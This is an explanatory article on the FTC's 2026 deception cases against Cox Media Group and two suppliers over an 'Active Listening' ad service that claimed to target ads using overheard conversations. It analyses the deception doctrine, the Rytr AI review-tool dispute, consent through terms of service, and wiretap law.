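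The case may still be weak evidence that recordings of household conversations were not for sale. CMG placed ads through both Google and Amazon and had a strong interest in offering real voice data, so one would expect it to have found a supplier if such recordings had been on sale. The FTC alleges that its supplier was selling email lists instead. But a supplier willing to pass off email lists as voice data had no need to buy recordings, and the lists were presumably cheaper.

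Real misuse of phone microphones also doesn't show that the service CMG described existed. Pan and colleagues describe the closest documented case, in which code from an advertising company, Silverpush, listened through phones for ultrasonic signals, which people can't hear, to track what they watched on television. They also cite an earlier study that found 234 apps in Google's store constantly monitoring for such signals. These apps used the microphone to track people, but they listened for the signals rather than for conversations.

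*Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a review of research on smart devices and young people's privacy, is more pessimistic. It concludes that devices can secretly record private conversations and that in some documented cases they do, often through voice assistants. On advertising, though, the review relies on work about what companies *may* do with always-on microphones. That possibility is a reason to keep testing devices, but the work doesn't document a company using the microphones to target ads.

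The evidence makes it unlikely that Apple, Google or Amazon routinely listens to ordinary conversations to choose ads. Such a programme would involve millions of devices that outsiders can buy and monitor, and many employees would have to keep it secret. The evidence against listening is much weaker for small apps, especially ones that might transcribe speech in the background and send out a few lines of text.

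### Why an ad can seem to follow a conversation

People who see an ad for something they have just talked about are usually right to think it was targeted, but advertisers often have ways other than listening to learn what they want. Free Press Journal's *Is Your Phone Listening To You?* (2026) lists searches, locations and purchases among the data that let advertisers predict this.

A couple who say they need a minivan, as in CMG's example, have probably already left other data that suggests it. They may have bought a second car seat, looked up the price of their old car or spent a Saturday near car dealerships. Any of these could lead to a minivan ad without a microphone. The conversation and the ad have the same cause, a growing family, so they tend to happen at about the same time.

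Location data can be precise. Pan and colleagues found several apps sending a location company the names and signal strengths of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which are enough to locate a phone without GPS. Advertising companies also share information with each other. In their Echo experiment, Iqbal and colleagues counted 41 companies that matched their identifiers for a visitor with Amazon's, and these companies also matched identifiers with 247 others.

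Other people's behaviour can also affect which ads someone sees. Suppose a person searches for a mattress and, the following week, recommends it to a friend over dinner at home, with both their phones on the same Wi-Fi network. The next day, the friend sees an ad for it, despite never having searched for a mattress. An advertiser who sees the two phones at one internet address may treat them as one household, or guess that friends have similar tastes. *Is your phone listening to your conversations?* (2026), an article from the Ghanaian news site Pulse, also suggests that people who spend time together see similar ads because of proximity and social connections.

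Sometimes a person has seen an ad before the conversation that seems to have triggered it. They might scroll past an ad for a hotel in Lisbon without paying attention to it, mention Lisbon to a friend that evening, and notice the same ad the next morning. Seeing the ad earlier may have prompted them to mention Lisbon.

Attention and memory also help explain why people think their devices are listening. The Pulse article says that people notice something more often once it is on their mind, and that they remember cases that fit what they already believe. In a hypothetical case where someone sees 100 ads a day and one in 200 happens to match something they said that day, they would see about 15 matches a month by chance. They might tell their friends about one of them, and they would forget nearly all of the 2,985 ads that matched nothing.

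Personal experience is poor evidence of whether devices listen in order to target ads, even when the person is careful and honest. Iqbal and colleagues visited the websites 25 times and used a separate, silent Echo to tell targeted ads from coincidence. Someone with a single phone has no such comparison and can't find out which ads would have appeared without the conversation.

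## The charges: deceiving customers and supplying the means to deceive

The FTC charged CMG and two suppliers, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, with deception. It charged only the suppliers with also giving another company the means to deceive its customers. The case was about what the three companies told small businesses about a single service, so the FTC did not have to settle whether phones eavesdrop in general.

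### The test for deception

Section 5 forbids deceptive practices but does not define them. The FTC (1983) explained how it would apply the term in a letter to the chairman of a House committee, known as the Policy Statement on Deception. Two commissioners dissented. The statement summarises earlier cases and is not a law. But according to Fair (2019), an outline of advertising law, the FTC attached it to a decision the following year, and a federal appeals court later cited it with approval in a dispute with the food company Kraft.

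Under the statement, the FTC must first identify a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC then asks how a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does.

The test is whether a claim is *likely* to mislead, so the FTC doesn't have to produce a customer who believed it or prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A roofer who pays $3,000 for a service that doesn't exist loses the same amount whether the seller lied or was careless.

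Evidence of intent still helps the FTC prove deception. If a company wanted customers to understand an ad in a certain way, the agency presumes this understanding was reasonable. If the company knew or should have known that a claim was false, the agency presumes the claim was material.

### Voice data, consent and location

The FTC alleges that the companies made three false claims: that the service collected and used voice data, that the people whose voices it used had consented, and that the lists contained only people in the area the customer had chosen.

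The voice claim fits the test most easily. CMG told businesses on its website, "We can identify buyers based on casual conversations in real time." The FTC presumes that an express claim like this one, about a product's main feature, is material. The price is further evidence, because under the 1983 statement, one way to show that a feature matters to buyers is to show that a product with it costs more than a similar product without it. CMG allegedly charged a significant markup on email lists that brokers sold without any claim about listening through microphones.

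The FTC quotes a passage from CMG's website that explained, fairly accurately, that a phone has to listen constantly to catch "Hey Siri". CMG then wrote that it "makes sense" that devices can't ignore everything else, and asked what an iPhone does "with all that info". A reader who followed this reasoning would conclude that the phone keeps the rest of the conversation and uses it for ads. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so the accurate explanation of "Hey Siri" would not have been much of a defence.

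According to the FTC, the consent claim was false because there was no voice data and nobody had agreed to its use in marketing. Consent mattered even though CMG never used such data, because the people it allegedly misled were advertisers, and the claim could affect their decision to buy. A dentist might want to reach people with toothache but refuse to buy the service if the patients had never agreed to be recorded. Some prospective customers asked CMG whether the service was lawful, which is good evidence that the answer mattered to them.

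The location claim required more interpretation. The FTC alleges that the companies represented the lists as containing consumers "solely" in particular areas, but none of the sales language it quotes includes that word. The agency inferred the claim from the sale of territories with a 10- or 20-mile radius. This seems fair, because a business that pays for a radius expects the people on the list to be inside it. CMG might have had an argument if 95% of them had been local, since people move and brokers' records go out of date. That argument would be much harder to make if, as alleged, only a fraction were local.

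### The name as a claim

In all three complaints, the FTC alleges that the companies made these claims partly "through the use of the service name". "Active listening" is also a term from counselling and management training, where it means paying close attention to a speaker. CMG could have argued that the name was a metaphor for attention to the market.

The argument would probably have failed. When a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the 1983 statement makes the seller responsible for the false one. CMG had also told people, in a headline alongside the name, that their devices were listening to them, so its customers had good reason to take the name literally.

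The allegation about the name made it harder for CMG to fix the problem with small print. In the statement, the FTC warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. But the statement also cites a 1976 case in which an appeals court rejected the FTC's view that no extra wording could make the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" acceptable, so a company can sometimes keep a misleading name if it explains the name clearly enough. It is hard to think of an explanation that would have made "Active Listening" acceptable, because the service didn't listen.

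### Where the three complaints differ

The FTC used much of the same text in its complaints against CMG, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, including the entire deception charge. The allegations behind the charge vary more, with *In the Matter of 1010 Digital Works LLC* differing from the other two complaints.

| | CMG | MindSift | 1010 Digital Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | Deception | Deception, and supplying the means to deceive | Deception, and supplying the means to deceive |
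| Main sources of the quoted claims | Website, presentations and coaching of staff | Presentations and language written for CMG | Presentations and language written for CMG and MindSift |
| Audience for the presentations | Customers considering buying the service | Customers considering "using or offering" it | Customers considering "using or offering" it |
| Claim about consent | Users "opted in" | Users "opted in", and had done so "explicitly" | Users "opted in", and had done so "explicitly" |

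The FTC attributes the same ghost-written answer, word for word, to both suppliers, so it isn't clear which of them drafted it. 1010 Digital Works allegedly wrote sales language for both MindSift and CMG, but the second charge against it covers only what it gave CMG. The FTC may have seen MindSift as 1010's partner in the scheme, and CMG as the outside company they supplied with sales language. Only the CMG complaint includes a denial that AI detected conversations, and that denial is not part of the charge.

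### Why a roofing company counts as a consumer

The FTC treated the customers in this case "as deceived consumers" even though they were businesses, not household shoppers, as Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals. The law supports this fairly easily. Section 5 forbids deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", and a roofing firm buying advertising is engaged in commerce. Like any other buyer, the firm is also at a disadvantage when it has to take the seller's word for what a product contains.

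A customer's being a business does affect what counts as reasonable, because when a company aims its claims at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond. The 1983 statement gives the example of a prescription drug advertisement for doctors, which the agency would judge by what doctors know. CMG's audience was people who ran businesses such as roofing firms or car dealerships in its local markets, and they may know a lot about roofs or cars but very little about how ad targeting works. If CMG had pitched only to national advertising agencies, whose staff buy audience data every week, it could have argued more plausibly that its audience should have seen through the pitch.

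A roofer could reasonably have believed CMG's claim, even though the theory that phones listen in order to target ads has been debunked repeatedly, as WIRED's *‘Creepy’ Listening Tool for Targeted Ads Didn’t Actually Work, FTC Says* (2026) notes. Many reasonable people still believe the theory, and CMG's customers heard it from an established local broadcaster that worked with Google and Amazon. CMG also wanted them to believe it, which under the FTC's rule is enough to presume that the belief was reasonable.

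Customers had few ways to catch the problem themselves. The FTC is more reluctant to bring deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because sellers of bad ones soon lose repeat customers. Active Listening was neither cheap nor easy to judge, since a customer could not find out whether the people on the list had said anything about roofs.

The FTC has also tried to protect advertisers other than CMG's customers. *FTC Sues Amazon for Allegedly Duping Advertisers* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the agency and 22 states sued Amazon over its search advertising auctions on 31 August 2026, five days after the FTC issued the Active Listening orders. In the auctions at issue, the winner was supposed to pay one cent more than the next-highest bid, so someone who bid $2.00 against a rival's $1.20 would owe $1.21. The FTC alleges that Amazon instead charged the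 full winning bid about 80% of the time. The Amazon case involves vastly more money and includes a charge of unfairness, but its alleged victims are also businesses that bought ads.

### Exaggeration and partial truth

The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. Some of CMG's liveliest lines seem at first to qualify. For example, CMG promised ads so well aimed that people would think "wow, they must be a mind reader", and no roofer buying the ads would have taken that literally.

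The problem is the sentence before the joke about mind reading, in which CMG stated as fact that access to microphones let its technology partner "aggregate and analyze voice data during pre-purchase conversations". The joke comments on how well the technology supposedly works. The 1983 statement discusses a similar case, in which a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because, alongside the company's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would make customers more likely to believe that the antenna was superior.

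One way to separate the two kinds of language, taken from an older FTC decision, is to ask whether a customer would expect the seller to have documents supporting the claim. A customer would expect them for the claim that voice makes up 40% to 50% of the data, but not for "Great for marketing? Definitely."

If 1% of the names had come from overheard conversations, the charge as written would have been difficult to sustain, because the FTC alleged that the companies did not collect or use voice data at all. The agency would have had to rewrite the charge around how much voice data the service used.

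The FTC would still have had ample grounds for a deception charge. CMG promised a weekly list of qualified customers "who have spoken about their need for your service or product". On a list of 2,000 names, this would have been true of only 20 people. The figure of 40% to 50% would have been at least 40 times too high. Even without these specific claims, the FTC could have relied on a 1960s case about a remedy for tiredness. The remedy worked only for the small minority of people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron, and the FTC found that this limitation was material.

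CMG's claims would have been true enough if a large enough share of the data had come from voice. If that share had been 45%, CMG's numerical claim would have been accurate, and the case would have been about surveillance. There is no fixed percentage at which deception stops, because it depends on what CMG had told the customer to expect.

### Customers who did well out of it

Some of the lists may have brought in business. A firm that paid CMG $3,000 and made $4,000 on two jobs it won through its list, for example, would have come out $1,000 ahead, and its owner might have been happy with the service.

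Customers were probably still injured under the FTC's test, which is whether they would have chosen differently if they had known the truth. If the firm could have bought much the same list from a broker for $500, it would have saved $2,500. The $500 price is invented, but the alleged significant markup implies that every buyer lost money in this way, regardless of how much the ads brought in.

The principle covers more than money. The FTC doesn't ask whether customers' preferences are sensible, and it cites *Algoma Lumber*, a 1930s Supreme Court decision about companies that sold one kind of pine under a name that suggested another. Customers have a valid complaint if a seller supplies something other than what they asked for, even if it works equally well.

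The false claims would not have influenced a customer who never believed in the microphones and simply wanted leads. That customer's purchase would not defeat the charge, because a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable customers. The customer's disbelief would be more relevant to how much money they should get back.

### Writing the lines for someone else

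The first charge covers what each company told its own customers. It doesn't fully address the claims made to CMG's customers, many of whom had probably never heard of MindSift or 1010 Digital Works. CMG made those claims, but the FTC alleges that these two suppliers had written many of them.

The second charge uses a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, under which a firm breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the materials they use to deceive. The FTC alleges that the suppliers gave CMG misleading language for its marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions.

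The FTC alleges that the supplier wrote answers for CMG's salespeople to use in winning over customers who had begun to doubt. Suppose a car dealer in Atlanta asks how a remark in somebody's kitchen could end up as a name on a list. The salesperson doesn't know and gives the supplier's explanation. It opens with "Our platform" and refers to the data "we consume", so the dealer would naturally think that CMG was describing its own system.

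Without the second charge, a supplier in this position could say it never spoke to the dealer. CMG could say it only repeated what its supplier told it. The doctrine lets the FTC hold the supplier responsible for its share of the deception while also charging the reseller for what it told its customers.

The FTC typically brings a charge of supplying the means to deceive together with a charge over the resulting deception, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. It did so here, alleging that the suppliers wrote the deceptive claims and, in a separate complaint, that CMG used them on its customers. Two years earlier, the FTC had tried to bring the first kind of charge without the second, which split the commission.

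### The dispute over Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. According to the FTC's complaint, subscribers could request 43 kinds of text, including emails, blogs and story plots. The agency objected to one, "Testimonial & Review". In September 2024 it charged Rytr with providing the means to deceive and with an unfair practice, as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of AI cases.

The FTC's main evidence was the detail the tool added to reviews. A subscriber could enter as little as a product name and receive a detailed review. The FTC alleged that the details often had nothing to do with what the subscriber had typed, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. For instance, someone who entered the name of a dog shampoo might get a review about a spaniel that stopped scratching within a week. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the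 agency concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

The commission approved the case by three votes to two, over the dissents of both Republicans, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. Ferguson's dissent started from the same elements of deception as the 1983 statement, which require a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. According to JD Supra's *Rytr or Wrong*, the dissenters argued that the critical element was a representation by the defendant itself. They wrote that the FTC's theory would apply equally to pencils, paper, printers and word processors, all of which people can use to write fake reviews. They also wanted proof of knowledge, so that a company would not be liable for every bad use a stranger makes of its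 product.

Outsiders were also divided. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, warned in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the case could have a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry. The consumer group Truth in Advertising supported the FTC. Its *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) argued that fake reviews lead people to spend their money badly and that AI had made the problem worse.

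The pencil comparison leaves out the FTC's best point, which is that the tool made up details such as the spaniel. If a tool routinely invents experiences its user never had, it is more like a ghost-writer than a pencil. But Rytr published nothing itself, and a real customer could ask for a draft, correct the details and post an honest review. The strength of the case against Rytr depends heavily on how many subscribers did that. No court examined the question, because Rytr settled. The final order, in December 2024, banned it from offering any service that generates reviews.

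The order lasted a year. The commission, now led by Ferguson, set it aside by a vote of 2–0 on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the commission decided that the facts alleged in the complaint did not violate Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. The second reason came from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review its existing orders for such burdens. This was the first order the FTC set aside under the plan. The FTC said Rytr agreed to the change, so again no judge heard opposing arguments.

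Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* points out that the decision's legal reasoning largely repeated the earlier dissents. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology because someone *could* misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty" (MLex, *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation*, 2025).

Five months later, the same bureau announced the Active Listening settlements, and Ferguson voted for them. He had not necessarily changed his mind about the doctrine. His objection in Rytr was to punishing a company for statements that other people might make with its product. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), issued the same day as that dissent, supported the action against DoNotPay, a company that had itself advertised its AI as "the world's first robot lawyer".

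### Why the sales scripts are an easier case

The charge against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works answers most of the dissenters' objections. The suppliers allegedly wrote the false statements, CMG allegedly passed them on to customers, and a script describing voice data that doesn't exist has no honest use. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026) distinguishes "selling the tool" from "writing the lie".

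It is less clear that the two suppliers knew the claims were false, and the FTC doesn't expressly allege that they did. It does allege that they resold email lists, and a company that buys a list from a broker presumably knows that it isn't buying recordings. The inference is a little weaker for MindSift, which allegedly used language written by 1010 Digital Works and whose co-founder had said that the technology came from an unnamed group. MindSift might have argued that it believed the claims too, but because it settled, no judge will rule on that argument.

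The distinction is clear at the extremes. If the suppliers had sold CMG plain email lists and described them honestly, and CMG alone had made up the claim about listening through microphones, the second charge would have had no basis. If a CMG employee had asked an ordinary chatbot for an exciting pitch and it had produced "Creepy? Sure", the chatbot's maker would be in Rytr's position, and the present commission would presumably take no action against it.

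The outcome is less clear for a company that sells software built to write pitches for audience data, if the software keeps adding unrequested claims about overheard conversations. The software would be a tool, as Rytr's was, but its maker would be supplying a specific falsehood about a specific product. The outcome would probably depend on what the maker knew, especially if customers had complained and it had changed nothing. The Rytr decision doesn't bind future commissioners to Ferguson's view. A commission with a different majority could return to the 2024 theory, and a court might eventually have to choose between the two.

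### Can CMG blame its vendor?

When the FTC announced the settlements, a CMG spokesperson told WIRED that the company's local marketing team had "relied on marketing materials provided to us by a third-party vendor". The spokesperson added, "We withdrew the materials expeditiously and stopped further use of the product." MediaPost's *Cox Falsely Claimed To Target Ads Based On Conversations, FTC Charges* carried the same statement, which did not name the vendor or include any dates.

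The FTC's own allegations about the sales scripts support the first part of this. The agency also says the suppliers gave presentations to customers who were thinking of "offering" the service, a description that fits CMG. The FTC never calls CMG a victim, but the complaints leave open the possibility that the suppliers fooled CMG's staff before CMG's staff misled anyone else.

CMG's reliance on its suppliers doesn't explain everything. CMG allegedly coached its employees to name well-known companies as sources of voice data so that customers would "know they are big players", and to point out that almost every app asks for microphone access. Neither instruction appears in the complaints against the suppliers. CMG may still have got them from a supplier, but the FTC presents them as CMG's own answer to customers who had doubts. Salespeople who repeatedly need coaching to answer the same objection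 have some reason to wonder whether it is right.

CMG was also much better placed than its customers to check. As an experienced reseller of online advertising, it could have asked to see a sample of the voice data, or a contract with any of the companies that supposedly provided it. Agencies that run online campaigns can usually see where their ads appear, so CMG might also have noticed that people on a list for Orlando lived in other states. It is not publicly known whether CMG made any such checks.

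CMG took down its web pages within weeks, which fits the spokesperson's claim that it withdrew the materials "expeditiously", but its presentations allegedly continued until mid-2024. By then CMG had publicly denied listening to anyone, so it almost certainly knew that people questioned the service. Although reliance on a vendor is a believable excuse for the autumn of 2023, it is a poor one for the following spring.

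Repeating a supplier's false claim in good faith isn't much of a defence to the charge, because the test for deception concerns what customers were likely to believe. The 1983 statement also notes that a company making a factual claim usually implies that it has grounds for it. A customer who heard CMG's figure for voice's share of the data would assume that the company had some basis for it beyond a supplier's script. The FTC did not bring a separate charge over missing evidence, and did not need to if the claim was false.

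Good faith might have mattered more to whether CMG had to repay customers. If CMG had fought the case and lost, the FTC would have needed a further court action to make it repay them. Under Section 19 of the FTC Act, the agency would have had to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. CMG could have pointed to the ghost-written scripts, and the FTC to the presentations that continued after December 2023. CMG avoided that public argument by settling for $880,000.

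## Consent: why accepting an app's terms is not opting in

Some of CMG's prospective customers wanted to know whether a service that listened to people at home could be lawful. CMG answered on its website that it was "totally legal" for devices to listen because consumers "usually give consent when accepting terms and conditions", 404 Media reported. In a post it later deleted, CMG told readers that an app's multi-page terms often included Active Listening "somewhere in the fine print", according to a passage copied by Eric Priezkalns, who writes about risk in the telecoms industry.

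Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. People accept terms of service when they install an app or set up a device.
2. Those terms give the company behind the app or device access to the microphone.
3. Access to the microphone includes recording conversations in order to target ads.
4. People have therefore opted in to Active Listening.

In the sales language that the FTC quotes, the sellers treated microphone access as opting in, without saying that users had agreed to the use of their voice data for advertising. CMG came closer to saying this in December 2023, when it told the marketing news site MarTech that apps and devices collected voice-based advertising data under terms "accepted by their users".

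The sellers made more confident claims about consent when customers asked questions. On its website, CMG claimed only that people "usually" consented, but according to the FTC, MindSift told customers that its data came "exclusively from users who have explicitly opted in".

### Accepting terms, allowing a microphone and opting in

Nearly everyone who sets up a phone or a television accepts some terms, but this shows very little about what they know. The sellers partly admitted this when they began their explanation to customers with "You may not realize it, but when you download apps". A person who doesn't realise they have agreed to something hasn't made an informed choice about it.

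Accepting the terms does not give most phone apps access to the microphone, contrary to CMG's claim. Apple since 2013 and Google since 2015 have required apps to request microphone access in a separate prompt, regardless of their terms. Someone can accept a recipe app's terms, deny it microphone access and still read recipes. CMG's claim is closer to the truth for smart speakers, which have their microphones on from the start.

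Tapping "Allow" in that box is more deliberate than accepting terms, but it still isn't consent to every use of the microphone. Suppose the recipe app asks for access so that cooks can search by voice. A cook who taps "Allow" has agreed to voice searches, but not to the app recording her family at dinner and selling what they say to a mortgage lender.

The FTC took the same view of location data in its 2024 case against InMarket, an advertising company with its own shopping apps. InMarket's users had tapped to allow access to their location in a system prompt, but the FTC alleged that neither the prompt nor the screens before it fully disclosed that their location would be used for advertising, according to complaint text published by the compliance-software vendor Clym.

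Opt-in consent is permission that a person gives by a separate, informed and deliberate act. A good way to check for it is to see what happens to someone who refuses. If a television displayed a separate request to record conversations in the room and pass them to advertisers, the owner could choose "No" and still watch television. If the recording is part of mandatory terms, an owner who objects can only return the television. Few people would choose "Yes" to such a request, so anyone selling this kind of data has an obvious reason to rely on the terms instead.

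As further proof of consent, the suppliers told customers that Google or Facebook would "validate they are opted in" when it matched the people on a list. The platform could recognise a person's account and might know whether they allow personalised ads, but that setting covers the ads they see, not recordings someone else has made of them. Google's rules for uploaded lists also make the advertiser responsible for having obtained the addresses properly, so Google was relying on the advertiser for the same assurance that the suppliers said Google would provide.

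### The FTC's statement about a service that worked

The FTC rejected the sellers' argument when it announced the settlements in May 2026. It wrote that clicking through mandatory terms "does not constitute 'opt-in consent' for such an invasive service", or for using voice data from inside people's homes. The agency did not say that accepting terms never counts as consent. It would presumably not act against a weather app that discloses in its terms that it counts how often people open it. On its Technology Law blog, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit interprets the statement to mean that the more invasive the collection, the more specific and conspicuous the consent must be.

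The FTC then added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting and using voice data without adequate consent "would itself violate Section 5". Without this sentence, a reader might conclude that the FTC objected only because the companies didn't provide the service they advertised.

The sentence about a working service appears in the FTC's press release but not in its charges against CMG, which consist of a single count about what the company told its customers. The agency's analysis of the settlement for public comment also omits it. The commissioners voted to issue the complaints and accept the agreements. CMG did not agree to the sentence, and nobody had to produce evidence for it, because the alleged facts involved no listening. A court would not have to follow it. Kelley Drye's *FTC Says "Listening" Service Was All Talk* attributes it to the press release, while Gordon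 and Lawrence (2026), in *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*, write more generally that the FTC "emphasized" the point.

Putting the statement in the complaint would have given it only a little more legal force. The FTC Act lets the agency seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does what the FTC has already condemned in an order against someone else, but consent orders don't count. A company that launched a real listening service would therefore not owe these penalties just because it knew about the CMG settlement.

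The statement is better evidence of what the FTC would do. RBR's *FTC, CMG Settle ‘Active Listening’ Customer Dupe Claims* reports that the agency repeated it when it made the orders final. The commissioners also came close to endorsing it in their letter of 26 August 2026 to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had asked them to add a consent requirement to the suppliers' orders. The Center argued that the orders as drafted suggested a company could collect private conversations without authorisation if it advertised the service accurately. The FTC replied that it "does not agree" and that the facts "did not involve actual surveillance products or services". The letter carries more authority than a press release because the FTC's secretary signed it "by direction of the Commission". But the commissioners only reject the Center's reading of the orders, and don't state that a working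 service would be illegal.

### How an unfairness case might have gone

Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC would probably have treated Active Listening as an unfair practice if it had worked. The FTC would have had to show an actual or likely injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. It had brought four earlier cases over similar kinds of data.

| Company | Data at issue | Main charges | Outcome |
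|---|---|---|---|
| Vizio | Second-by-second viewing on 11 million televisions | Unfair tracking and deception | $2.2 million settlement with the FTC and New Jersey, February 2017 |
| Amazon (Alexa) | Voice recordings, including children's, and location | Violations of children's privacy rules and broken promises about deletion | $25 million settlement, May 2023; court order, July 2023 |
| InMarket | Phone location | Three counts of unfairness and one of deception | Proposed order, January 2024; final order, May 2024 |
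| Kochava | Phone location | Unfairness | Proposed settlement, May 2026; court order, June 2026 |

The Vizio case most closely resembles what CMG described, because it involved a household device that collected data for advertisers by default. Vizio called the feature "Smart Interactivity" and told owners it enabled programme offers and suggestions. The settlement required Vizio to show owners a prominent notice, separate from its terms, and then get their express consent. Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chairman, supported the settlement but questioned the unfairness charge. She wrote that the agency could not call a practice unfair mainly on public policy grounds and had to examine more closely whether sharing viewing data caused substantial injury. Her doubt would have been harder to maintain about Active Listening, since conversations reveal much more about people, including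 their illnesses and debts, than their choice of programmes does.

The Alexa case involved voices, but it is of limited use here because the recordings came from people talking to Alexa. The FTC's main complaints were that Amazon kept children's recordings for too long and failed to delete data when parents asked. The children's privacy rules apply to online services that are aimed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting a child's data, so they might not have covered a company that recorded whole households without knowing who was speaking.

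In one of four counts against InMarket listed by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the FTC alleged that the company collected location data through other companies' apps without checking whether those apps told people it would be used for advertising. Active Listening would have had the same weakness if it had worked, because CMG was relying on terms that other companies had written and their users had accepted. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Finalizes Deal Blocking Sensitive Location Data Tracking* (2024), InMarket may no longer sell or license sensitive location data and had to destroy what it had already collected unless people consented.

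A judge ruled on a disputed unfairness claim only in the case against Kochava, a data broker. The FTC sued in 2022, and the judge dismissed its first complaint in May 2023 because the agency had not alleged enough to show that Kochava's sales created a "significant risk" of concrete harm, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The FTC rewrote the complaint, and in February 2024 the judge let it proceed. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* quotes the ruling that an invasion of privacy "may constitute an injury" under Section 5. The judge also accepted that harm from the sale of similar data could show that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm. The 2024 ruling only allowed the case to continue, and Kochava settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

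If a court followed the same reasoning, the FTC would have a good chance of showing injury from a service that tied people's conversations to their email addresses. CMG could reply that nobody loses money by seeing an ad for a roofer, but it would have to persuade the court to consider only the ad and not the recording.

The terms of service would matter most to whether people could reasonably avoid the injury. In its complaint against Kochava, the FTC alleged that people could not avoid harm from collection they didn't know about. The sellers would answer that the terms disclosed the collection, but their own words, "You may not realize it", would make that harder to argue. The article in the Yale Journal on Regulation accepts that consent can affect whether an injury is reasonably avoidable but argues that "check-the-box" consent may not be enough.

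The service would have had some benefits. A homeowner with a leak might be glad to hear from a roofer, and the roofer would waste less money on ads. But a company could get much of this benefit by recording only people who agreed when asked, so the FTC could argue that the court should weigh only the extra benefit of recording everyone else.

The Kochava settlement also shows in detail what the FTC regards as adequate consent. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), a person must first see a clear explanation of what the company will collect and why, separate from any terms of service. Their agreement must then be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". The FTC filed this proposed order 17 days before it announced the Active Listening settlements, and one of its lawyers, Michael Sherling, worked on both. The US District Court for the District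 of Idaho's version, *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), followed on 25 June.

Even with this kind of consent, Kochava can sell data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches only if it also has a direct relationship with the person and uses the data for a service they directly requested. CMG could not have met a similar rule for voice data, because the people on its lists had not asked CMG for anything. The FTC was less strict about location data that Kochava's subsidiary buys from suppliers. The subsidiary can check for express consent "if available", or confirm that people "specifically consent", a phrase the order doesn't define. The order binds only Kochava and the subsidiary.

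### A phone owner and her two guests

A working service would also have had to comply with the federal Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to secretly record a private conversation with a device. The Act usually allows the recording if one party to the conversation agreed beforehand, unless its purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

Suppose Dana, who lives in Orlando, has accepted the terms of every app on her phone. Her friends Luis and Priya come to dinner. Dana leaves her phone on the table next to them while she is in the kitchen, and Luis tells Priya he needs a better mortgage rate. The service detects the word "mortgage" and adds Dana's email address to a lender's list, because the phone is hers.

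Dana's acceptance of the terms doesn't make this recording lawful. She was not a party to the conversation, so she could not consent to the recording on her friends' behalf, however broad the terms were. The sellers' best answer is probably that Luis accepted the same app's terms on his own phone, but they would need to show that he did and that those terms covered recordings made by other people's phones.

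If Dana comes back and joins the conversation, her consent could be enough under federal law, provided accepting the terms counts as consent. It would not be enough in Florida, where everyone in a private conversation generally must agree. California has a similar rule, which Gizmodo raised when CMG's sales deck leaked. CMG offered national coverage, so it could not have relied on Dana's consent alone in every state where it sold the service.

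It is also doubtful that Dana consented at all. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), the federal appeals court that covers Georgia and Florida held that a saleswoman who accepted her employer's policy of monitoring sales calls had not agreed to let it listen to all of a personal call. The court added that knowing someone *can* monitor a call does not amount to consent. A phone owner who knows that an app can use the microphone is in much the same position.

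CMG's public statement that its businesses did not listen to conversations would not have been a complete defence. The Wiretap Act also covers people who intentionally use the contents of a conversation when they know, or have reason to know, that someone recorded it illegally. A court can award each victim $10,000 or more without proof of financial loss. Awards of $10,000 to 1,000 people would total $10 million, more than ten times what the three companies agreed to pay the FTC. The companies would not face this liability if, as the FTC alleges, they had no recordings.

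### Terms that courts enforce

The sellers could reply that American courts often hold people to terms they never read. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), a federal appeals court enforced an arbitration clause against a passenger who could read it only by following a link on the sign-up screen. Online business would be difficult if customers could escape any contract by saying they had not opened it.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to privacy. In *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), users sued Facebook for collecting data about their visits to health websites, arguing that health information required more specific consent. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in an unpublished decision because the users had accepted policies disclosing that Facebook tracked them on other sites and used the data for advertising. If an app's terms had disclosed as clearly that conversations would be recorded for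 advertising, the sellers would have had a serious defence against a lawsuit by Dana.

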